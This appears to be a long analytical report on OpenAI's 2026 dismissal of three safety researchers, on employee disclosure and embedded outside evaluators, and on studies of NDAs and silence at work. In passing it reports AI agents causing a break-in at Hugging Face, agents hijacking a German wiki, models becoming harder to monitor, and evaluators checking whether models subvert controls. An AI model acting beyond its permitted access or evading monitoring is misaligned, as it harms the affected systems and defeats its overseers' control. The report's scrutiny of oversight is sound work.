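Within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. In September its security investigators called in several people, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, which are deleted after a time the users choose.

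A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the employees, whom it did not name, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

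The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Each describes a different reason.

| | What OpenAI gave as the reason, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were wrong | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals |
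| **Balesni** | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The same comment about Signal |
| **Wang** | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked | The company had no problem with the access itself |

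Wang says the executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and, she says, told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's comment makes her dismissal harder to understand, because if the access was acceptable, the company must have objected to something else, such as how she used it, and it hasn't said publicly what.

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that the weak and differing reasons given to three people at the same hour were probably pretexts. That is a fair suspicion, but investigators who examine phones, chats and email accounts for one leak may also find several unrelated breaches, and a company may prefer to act on all of them at once so that nobody has time to delete evidence. OpenAI also questioned other employees, and no dismissals beyond these three are publicly known.

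Korbak's Signal chats may have broken OpenAI's written rule against unauthorised channels even if they contained nothing confidential. He told The Wall Street Journal that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a chat if someone steals the phone. But once the messages are deleted, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether anything was leaked.

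Greenblatt denied leaking any confidential information to The Information and said he never shares such information with reporters. In the comments the newspaper printed, he did not address whether OpenAI staff had told him anything confidential. METR has since hired him, and both METR and Redwood say they take confidentiality seriously.

### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being The Information's source and say they don't know who was. They do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while they worked on it.

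That last claim may matter more than the denials, because an employee can break a new rule by doing what everyone did before it was adopted. "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal," they wrote, colleagues have to guess where the line is. But they don't say which rules changed or when, so outsiders can't check their conduct against the rules in force at the time.

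The letter also mentions rumours about a "shared board-level memo". The researchers call this a mistaken assumption and say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. The last request included written rules on how staff may work with those groups.

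OpenAI answered on 9 October in a note from its research leaders, who said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The note, which Financial Express reproduces in full, does not describe the breach. The leaders wrote that they would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and that they encouraged critical debate. They also agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to keeping models monitorable.

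The researchers suspect other motives. Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company fired the researchers for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, the Associated Press reported.

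On 12 September Altman welcomed the idea of giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. The dismissals followed two days later. Koch points to this timing and argues that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. However, a company can share its files with evaluators through an approved process and still forbid employees from talking to them privately, just as a bank gives auditors its records but may not want clerks texting them about customers.

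The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but that hasn't happened. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November, though all three researchers object to the terms.

### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman and asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who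 share safety information.

The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI to promise not to fire anyone for sharing safety information. OpenAI could make that promise and still argue that a model's design is a trade secret, even when the design makes the model hard to monitor.

In the letter, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar didn't mention those warnings. Casar had already made clear in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that he thought the reply inadequate.

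Neither OpenAI nor the lawmakers appear to have published any reply to the October letter. The letter's deadline had no legal force because Democrats were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas. They will gain that power when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). A committee could then demand the investigation file and read it in private if it contains technical secrets.

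A court might also see some of OpenAI's records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, and over an internal culture that he said put growth ahead of safety. The suit does not concern the dismissals, but two of the fired researchers worked on the Hugging Face investigation, so their messages about it could become evidence.

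### What the three are supposed to have shared

The public still doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled. It could be any of the following:

- **An opinion.** Balesni might have told Greenblatt that he thought less readable designs were dangerous. OpenAI would have had little to protect, and firing him for it would contradict the company's claim that it welcomes criticism.
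- **A non-public fact about safety.** Someone might have said, before the release, that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. This would have breached confidentiality, though OpenAI published the same fact soon afterwards.
- **A technical secret.** Someone might have explained how the new design worked. A competitor could have used that explanation.
- **Nothing confidential.** The offence might have been the unapproved app, the email account or a loss of trust with no leak behind it.

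OpenAI's phrase "beyond what's outlined in the letter" suggests that the company knows of something the researchers left out. The researchers may not know what it is. Korbak says he received no details of what he had said or when, and in the letter the researchers deny rumours as well as allegations.

OpenAI could narrow this down without revealing the secret. Its board could ask an independent lawyer to read the file and publish only which of these descriptions fits each person. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, and thezvi accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may have legal, ethical and practical reasons for saying so little. Publishing only the category would be compatible with most of those reasons, although the researchers might want to be asked for consent first.

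### Commercial confidentiality rather than China

OpenAI did not mention China or national security in its statement of 1 October, its comments to Forlini or its note of 9 October. It cited trust and its rules about sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal described the model designs as secrets that could decide "the biggest commercial race in history", and the worry it attributed to Glaese was about intellectual property.

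OpenAI's November remark about "national importance" was a reply to a question from The Indian Express about complaints of lax security, and did not concern the dismissals.

The China argument may still have had an indirect effect. OpenAI's January policy cites national security as a reason for keeping trade secrets from outsiders, and the company expanded the security team that asked for the phones partly because it feared foreign theft. But any company protecting a valuable design from American competitors would have had reason to investigate this leak, and commercial secrecy can explain everything in the public record about the dismissals.

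### What colleagues can learn, and what nobody can infer

Case reports are good evidence of how a company applies its rules. OpenAI's staff now know that investigators might ask to see a personal phone, which an ordinary reader wouldn't have learned from the company's policy. An employee might now hesitate to use her phone even for a disclosure that has nothing to do with model design, such as a report to California's attorney general, which the policy allows.

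Staff also know that talking to an approved evaluator in the wrong app can get them into trouble, but not whether the app alone would have been enough to get Korbak dismissed. An employee who can't tell which part of his conduct led to his dismissal may avoid using Signal, talking to METR and complaining publicly about monitoring, although only using Signal clearly breaks a rule.

OpenAI may have learned from Aschenbrenner's case to explain less. thezvi points out that Aschenbrenner says he was told explicitly which action got him fired, and that this made the company look worse. A vague statement gives critics less to attack, but staff also learn less from it, so a company that protects its reputation this way may frighten employees whose conduct it would not have objected to.

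Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is the most direct evidence of a chilling effect in either case, but it is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company. thezvi quotes several former employees who criticised the dismissals and notes that people still at OpenAI hadn't commented. They may be afraid, know too little to comment, or think the company was right. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

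The motive is much harder to establish. Wang had helped to popularise the idea of "pacing" AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of it. Most of them evidently weren't dismissed for signing, which counts against the theory that OpenAI was removing everyone who wanted to slow down. OpenAI could still have wanted to make an example of three prominent people, since a company can't easily fire 394.

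To tell whether OpenAI fired critics for breaking a rule or for their criticism, one would need to compare them with other employees who did the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people at OpenAI had exchanged disappearing messages with outsiders about their work, and that 20 of them were public critics of the company. If OpenAI fired three of the critics and none of the other 180, their criticism would seem to have played a part. If it also fired 27 of the others, the rate would be 15% in both groups, and the figures would not suggest that critics were singled out. OpenAI could work out the real figures, but it hasn't released them.

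Two cases cannot show how often AI companies punish people for disclosure. The public hears about a dismissal when a journalist finds out or the employee talks, and may never hear about one that ends in a quiet settlement. Other employees may have told outsiders far more than Aschenbrenner did and kept their jobs because nobody noticed or objected. The lack of a similar public case at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI could mean that staff there speak freely, that they never take the risk, or that the companies handle disclosures more discreetly.

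## What employees still say in public and may tell outside evaluators

In summer 2026, staff at the leading AI companies publicly criticised their own industry by signing "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees backed it. Only thirteen people had signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier, but that letter asked for the freedom to disclose confidential facts, which employees did not need in order to give an opinion about the speed of development.

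### Opinions

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on social media that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". "It's what we've all been saying," one of his colleagues wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Irish Times. "It's just public-facing now."

Coxon was quitting, but employees who kept their jobs also spoke out. The same day, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

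The group chat suggests that many employees had held such views for some time without publishing them. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had been afraid of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". Employees could have this fear even at a company that kept no secrets. Their contracts don't explain the delay very well, because OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped most of their non-disparagement clauses in 2024.

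Speaking up had become easier by September. The break-in at Hugging Face had made the danger look more real, and each new speaker made the next one less conspicuous. Support from the top may have helped at OpenAI, where Altman told a staff meeting that week that he was willing to slow down alongside competitors. It less easily explains the first posts at Anthropic, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay calling for slower progress on the Saturday, four days after Hubinger's post.

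The employees who speak out may not be typical. Curi reports that some outspoken researchers are among the best-paid scientists in the world, and that companies let top researchers post about the AI race fairly freely. A company will hesitate to fire someone it can't replace, but such people also have more to lose. For example, a hypothetical engineer with $2 million in equity and a 5% chance of losing it has an expected loss of $100,000. A top researcher with $100 million has the same expected loss if the chance is only 0.1%. Top researchers who speak anyway may think they are very unlikely to be punished, or may be rich enough not to mind losing some of the money.

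Employees' opinions seem to have had some influence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees told Curi they had helped push OpenAI towards working with state lawmakers on regulation. OpenAI said what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions.

The New York Times article mentions that competition from Chinese start-ups might make American companies reluctant to slow down, but more than 1,000 employees signed a letter asking for a slowdown. Some of them may still believe that revealing a technical secret would help China, since signing didn't require them to reveal one.

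### Facts

An outsider can't tell whether Hubinger's estimate rests on unpublished test results or on public arguments. Coxon cited evidence, but it was already public. He said that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had increased his concern, and The Wall Street Journal reports that METR's investigation of the break-in had shocked him. OpenAI had revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible for the break-in, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

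Employees disclosed non-public facts when reporters didn't name them. A dozen people at the leading companies talked to The New York Times for the September article. It quotes messages from a private staff chat and reports what Altman told his employees, according to two people who were there. Two people with knowledge of the matter said companies feared that agreeing with each other to slow down could break antitrust law. An employer could easily regard all of this as confidential. But none of it shows how a particular model failed a test, and the account of Altman's remarks probably did him no harm.

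The table sorts the main disclosures of 2026 by speaker and content.

| Disclosure | Who spoke | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| **"Pacing the Frontier", summer** | More than 1,000 employees | An opinion |
| **Coxon's resignation, September** | A named researcher who was leaving | An opinion, based at least partly on public incidents |
| **Posts by Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch, September** | Named researchers who still had their jobs | Opinions |
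| **Interviews with The New York Times, September** | Mostly unnamed employees | Opinions and non-public facts about company politics |
| **The Information's article on Astra's design, September** | An unknown source, who may not have been an employee | A safety fact and possibly a technical secret |
| **Report of earlier warnings about monitoring at OpenAI, by late October** | Two employees warned executives; the newspaper's own source isn't public | A non-public fact about safety |

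In these cases, no current employee who spoke under their own name disclosed a non-public fact about safety. This fits the idea that employees share opinions more freely than specific facts, but the table also shows that facts can get out if the source stays anonymous. Anonymity makes a warning safer to give but also easier to dismiss. When Pachocki called The Information's article "confused", readers couldn't ask the source for evidence.

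A more innocent explanation for the pattern is that the employees who spoke under their own names may have known nothing alarming that OpenAI and METR hadn't already published. Ruling this out would require knowing what they knew, and news coverage wouldn't show anything they had successfully kept secret.

Some employees want to do more than express opinions. In September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal side project. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin encouraged people who stay in their jobs to ask how they can use their leverage. But the coalition's members need to know whether a company has kept a commitment before they can hold the company to it. They can discuss a skipped test with colleagues who already know about it, but telling a member at another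 company could breach a confidentiality agreement.

### Warnings that stayed inside

The public learned only after the Hugging Face break-in that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier. Some evidence suggests that better monitoring would have helped. At the end of October, according to Constantin, OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events. The replay doesn't prove that the same system would have worked in July, because engineers who already know what went wrong can build a monitor that catches it. If it had worked, staff would have had more than a day to intervene.

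The two employees could have described the problem without explaining how any model worked. OpenAI's policy also allowed them to go to a regulator, but it isn't known whether they did. They may have feared retaliation, or seen the matter as an ordinary disagreement over testing that executives were entitled to settle. Only fear of retaliation would make their case an example of a chilling effect.

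Outsiders have also revealed problems that OpenAI apparently knew about long before the public did, such as its agents' hijacking of the German wiki and the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum. No named employee was the first to tell the public about either incident.

These delays are stronger evidence that employees stay silent than the September posts are that they speak openly. Employees can post opinions without revealing anything the public could use to check the company, whereas one sentence from an employee about the wiki would have revealed that the agents were getting out of control. But a company needs some time to investigate an incident, and an employee who announces it on the first day may get the cause wrong.

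### How far evaluators can see

Employees could tell an outside evaluator about problems they don't want to raise only with a manager or make public. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. Its example is whether the company's monitors cover every place it uses a model. The two OpenAI employees complained about a similar gap. An evaluator who tests only the finished model is unlikely to find such a gap, but might hear about it from an engineer.

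OpenAI's earlier arrangements gave evaluators little freedom. METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. After the Hugging Face break-in, the outside investigators at first had only two days on site, later extended to six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

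On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check whether OpenAI's own safety tests are good enough, and Goodfire will examine what happens inside models as they train. The table compares these agreements with the one between Anthropic and METR, announced in October.

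| | People and time | What evaluators can see | Talking to employees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with a colleague; architecture needs approval | METR has published its main conclusions about AI research, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
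| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Six people for four months | Code, training data and unfinished versions of models, for agreed questions, models and periods | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions and must confirm most of what employees say |
| **METR at OpenAI** | One assessment, and a second still under discussion | Versions of the model from one training run, with records of its behaviour and of misbehaviour that monitors caught | Not listed in OpenAI's description of METR's access | Publication terms unclear |
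| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Six weeks from early December, with a longer study planned for 2027 | A handful of models, selected safety tests and documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | No results about internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Specialists in how models work internally | Training runs and the inner workings of models | Works closely with OpenAI's researchers, who are its main audience | Goodfire will publish some lessons |

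Anthropic is open with outside evaluators by default and lists exceptions, while OpenAI lists what each evaluator may see. An engineer at Anthropic can therefore assume she may talk to METR about a skipped test, but an engineer at OpenAI first has to check whether the list covers her, the evaluator and the subject.

Anthropic's exception for architecture could still weaken an important warning. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, an Anthropic employee may tell METR that monitoring has become harder, but she needs approval to explain why. Her warning could still be quite useful without that explanation, because METR could compare the new model's written reasoning with an older model's.

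### What evaluators may publish

Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information based on what employees say in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it in an "attestation" or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the text thezvi quotes.

A rule like this can prevent mistakes. Employees often know only part of a story, and an evaluator who publishes a rumour may mislead the public. But the rule also lets the company decide whether to confirm facts it may find embarrassing. If the company refused, it would look bad and readers could draw conclusions from the refusal, but they might never learn exactly what the employee said.

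OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Those reasons are broad enough that OpenAI could withhold an embarrassing test result on the grounds that it would also help a competitor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore treats Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work as essential to the deal.

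Transluce has a similar right to disclose which requests OpenAI declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public wouldn't hear about a danger Transluce found in such a model, at least while the model stayed inside the company.

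Companies with redaction rights don't always hide much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on access to models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. More was hidden in METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research, where the best evidence concerned how the company builds its models. That assessment still raised concern about how close companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI, and led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

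### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

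Korbak, Balesni and Wang, whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. They argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised so much. He said nobody had a good answer. The three have a dispute with the company, but Transluce's own description supports their main point.

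Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has a say over who investigates it and what they see. The magazine acknowledges that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Its objection is weaker against screening visitors for security risks and conflicts of interest, which Transluce says OpenAI may do and which any company would want to do before showing them unreleased models. But the objection is sound when OpenAI also chooses which employees visitors speak to, because it can then steer them away from people with complaints.

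thezvi points out that none of the four projects sets out to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also welcomes the agreements, because the evaluators are credible and no one forced the company to let them in.

OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in judging safety claims. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for evaluators included time to fix weaknesses before anyone publishes them. Such a delay is sensible if publication would help an attacker, but less so if the finding is that managers broke a promise.

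Neither company has named China as a reason for these terms. Anthropic says information about architecture has a high risk of leaking, and OpenAI cites intellectual property and security. The security concern may include foreign spies, but a company worried only about American competitors could have written nearly all the same restrictions.

### Can an employee tell an evaluator what the company would rather keep?

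Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with an employee the company hasn't approved for such conversations, according to NPR. An unapproved engineer who wanted to tell Apollo that managers had skipped a safety test would probably lose her anonymity before giving her evidence. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to talk to more employees, but those requests also go to the company.

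An approved engineer can talk to Apollo directly, but Apollo must send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). If Apollo then asks for confirmation that someone skipped a test, OpenAI learns that somebody mentioned it. If the company had approved 20 employees and only two of them knew about the skipped test, it could easily guess who talked.

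She would be safer giving Apollo a lead it can check. If Apollo has access to both the list of planned tests and the results, she could suggest comparing them, and it may find the gap without relying on her word. It could then publish the finding without an attestation, subject to redaction. This works only if the test relates to one of the questions OpenAI agreed to let Apollo study. Transluce may be better placed in 2027, when it plans to examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

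An engineer at Anthropic can tell METR about the skipped test with more confidence because her employer has encouraged her to share such things. That encouragement should protect her from being accused of breaking confidentiality, but managers may still learn who spoke and hold it against her when they decide on promotions.

Neither engineer can rely on a statute that names evaluators as protected recipients. OpenAI's policy gives its engineer more freedom to write to California's attorney general than to talk to an expert working in the same building.

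Outside evaluators could make it safer for employees to talk to them by asking every approved employee the same question, such as whether anyone has skipped a planned test. If the evaluators then asked for confirmation of what they had heard, it would be harder to tell who had raised the subject. OpenAI could also promise not to try to find out who told an approved evaluator something, and let any employee ask for a private meeting.

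## Surveys and statistical studies of silence at work

Nobody appears to have published a survey of staff at the frontier AI companies that gives its sample size and response rate. Such a survey could show how many employees stay silent, and why. Better evidence comes from other industries, where economists have studied what workers did after the law changed.

### Surveys of AI staff

OAISIS/Third Opinion, one of the groups behind the June 2025 paper by Wilson and colleagues, surveyed AI employees anonymously and found that they didn't know of channels for reporting concerns or feared retaliation if they used them. The paper gives no percentages for this result but quotes some respondents.

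One of them hadn't known of any government channel and believed that using one "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". That belief may well have been wrong, since rules such as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 bar companies from using their agreements to block certain reports. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", so a law against dismissal would do little to reassure that person.

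*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post from AIWI's campaign, reports interviews with current and former insiders. Many didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system, and one felt uncomfortable even asking about it. The post contains the same sentence about subtle consequences, so the two sources share at least one respondent and aren't fully independent.

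In 2026 AIWI began a more systematic survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up, the channels people know of and how companies evaluate concerns. The core part takes five minutes and an optional second part takes ten. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. AIWI plans to publish a report but doesn't appear to have done so yet.

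In its survey, AIWI has to reassure people who fear being traced while keeping out people who don't work at these companies. Respondents may skip any question, including the one about their employer. To verify respondents, AIWI controls where it recruits them and asks about trivial details that only an insider would know. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. These statements may refer to different kinds of data, but they might still deter a wary engineer from taking part.

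Companies can also object to outsiders contacting their staff. According to Transformer, AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter after asking a company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

Even a survey with hundreds of replies could mislead if fear affects who answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of a company's 3,000 employees (20%) fear retaliation. If 5% of the fearful employees and 10% of the others reply, 30 of the 270 replies (11%) come from fearful employees. If instead 20% of the fearful employees and 5% of the others reply, 120 of the 240 replies (50%) do. The response rate is 9% in the first case and 8% in the second, so readers can't use it to tell whether the survey understates or overstates fear.

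Surveys of companies show what the companies say about their policies, not whether employees speak up. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said that their policies protect people who report in good faith, though their staff may not know this.

AIWI has also published 22 cases, chosen from more than 70 it reviewed. Six involve named whistleblowers, some from outside frontier AI, such as a Tesla employee. The other 16 are anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. In all six named cases, AIWI found that the person first tried to raise the problem internally and that some change at the company followed. These cases can't be used to estimate how often speaking up works, because they leave out anyone who complained internally, got nowhere and gave up.

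Some engineers may stay quiet for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified problems such as unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. Such interviews can reveal a reason for silence but not how common it is, and perhaps few or none of these engineers had worked at a frontier company.

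### What government agencies hear

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, published the report *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* in 2026. For it, GAO staff interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organisations, most of which help whistleblowers or advise employers on handling reports.

The most direct evidence came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Its officials said some people had refused to cooperate, or limited their cooperation, because of an NDA. Some NDAs require signers contacted by law enforcement to tell the company under investigation. Other people answered the FTC's questions only after notifying the company, which gave it time to prepare its own answers. An NDA can therefore weaken an investigation even if the witness eventually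 talks.

Most of the six organisations said that broad or unclear NDAs can deter people even when no court would enforce them, because employees may not realise they are unenforceable. The specialists also mentioned deterrents that don't depend on NDAs, such as lawyers' fees and the fear of being blacklisted throughout an industry.

GAO didn't try to measure how many people stay silent. It chose its interviewees by judgement rather than at random, and several of the organisations it interviewed exist to help whistleblowers, so they mostly meet people who have at least considered speaking up. The FTC can't protect its sources from retaliation, so some of those who blamed their NDA may also have feared losing their jobs.

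Counting reports wouldn't solve the problem. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received more than 14,000 tips from just two people.

### Three state laws and 3.65 million reviews

Workers rate their employers more highly in industries where NDAs are common. Either the NDAs suppress complaints, or good employers happen to use more NDAs. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, used changes in the law to separate these explanations.

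After the #MeToo movement drew attention to sexual harassment, three states limited the use of NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's law took effect on 1 January 2019, New Jersey's on 18 March 2019 and Illinois's on 1 January 2020. New Jersey's law covered only discrimination, harassment and retaliation. Companies could still use NDAs to protect trade secrets.

The economists examined reviews on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees anonymously rate an employer from one to five stars and describe its pros and cons. Their main analysis used about 3.65 million reviews from January 2015 to June 2021. They used a separate survey of 33,000 workers to estimate the share of people in each of 15 industries who had signed an NDA.

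They couldn't simply compare ratings before and after the laws, because much else changed in those years. Comparing the three states with the rest of the country wasn't enough either, because the three states also adopted other measures against harassment, which may have improved workplaces and raised ratings. So the economists relied on the fact that a limit on NDAs should matter most where NDAs are common:

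1. Within the three states, they measured how ratings changed in industries with many NDAs compared with industries with few.
2. They made the same comparison in the other states.
3. They subtracted the second result from the first.

The first step removes anything that affected all industries in a state equally, such as a new rule on harassment training. The subtraction removes anything that affected an industry nationwide, such as a bad year for banks. Economists call this a triple-difference design. In simplified form, the equation is:

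rating = β × (1 if the law is in force, otherwise 0) × (share of workers with NDAs) + adjustments for state, industry, month and firm

The estimate of β was −0.27 stars. In an average industry, where about 60% of workers had NDAs, the laws therefore lowered ratings by 0.27 × 0.6, or 0.16 stars, which is 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48. The table shows the same calculation for four industries.

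| Industry | Workers with NDAs | Implied fall in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 41% | 0.11 stars |
| Manufacturing | 57% | 0.15 stars |
| Information | 65% | 0.18 stars |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 70% | 0.19 stars |

The final version of the study came out in 2026 with slightly larger effects. According to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary by the Upjohn Institute, which employs one of the economists, ratings fell by about 6%, mostly at firms that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more on their employer's bad side and no more on its good side.

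Reviewers also became less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. If workplaces had merely got worse, reviewers would have had no obvious reason to reveal more about themselves.

The design can't separate the effect of the legal change from that of anything else that hit particular industries in these three states alone, such as local closures during the pandemic. No industry had fewer than 41% of its workers under NDAs, so the figure for an average industry depends on the assumption that the effect would shrink steadily to zero where nobody had signed one. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the effects on ratings and on hidden details to news coverage of NDAs rather than to the legal change.

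The laws freed workers to describe unlawful conduct, but reviewers also gave lower scores for lawful matters such as career opportunities and senior management. Reviewers may have felt freer to criticise in general, which would mean the old agreements had also deterred speech that the laws did not cover. Or people who could now write about harassment may have given their employer lower scores on everything.

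### Reports to regulators and the press

Sockin and colleagues also found that complaints to two federal agencies rose after the laws passed. One handles job discrimination and the other, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), handles workplace safety. Similarly, Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found that OSHA carried out significantly more inspections prompted by whistleblowers in states that restricted NDAs than in other states.

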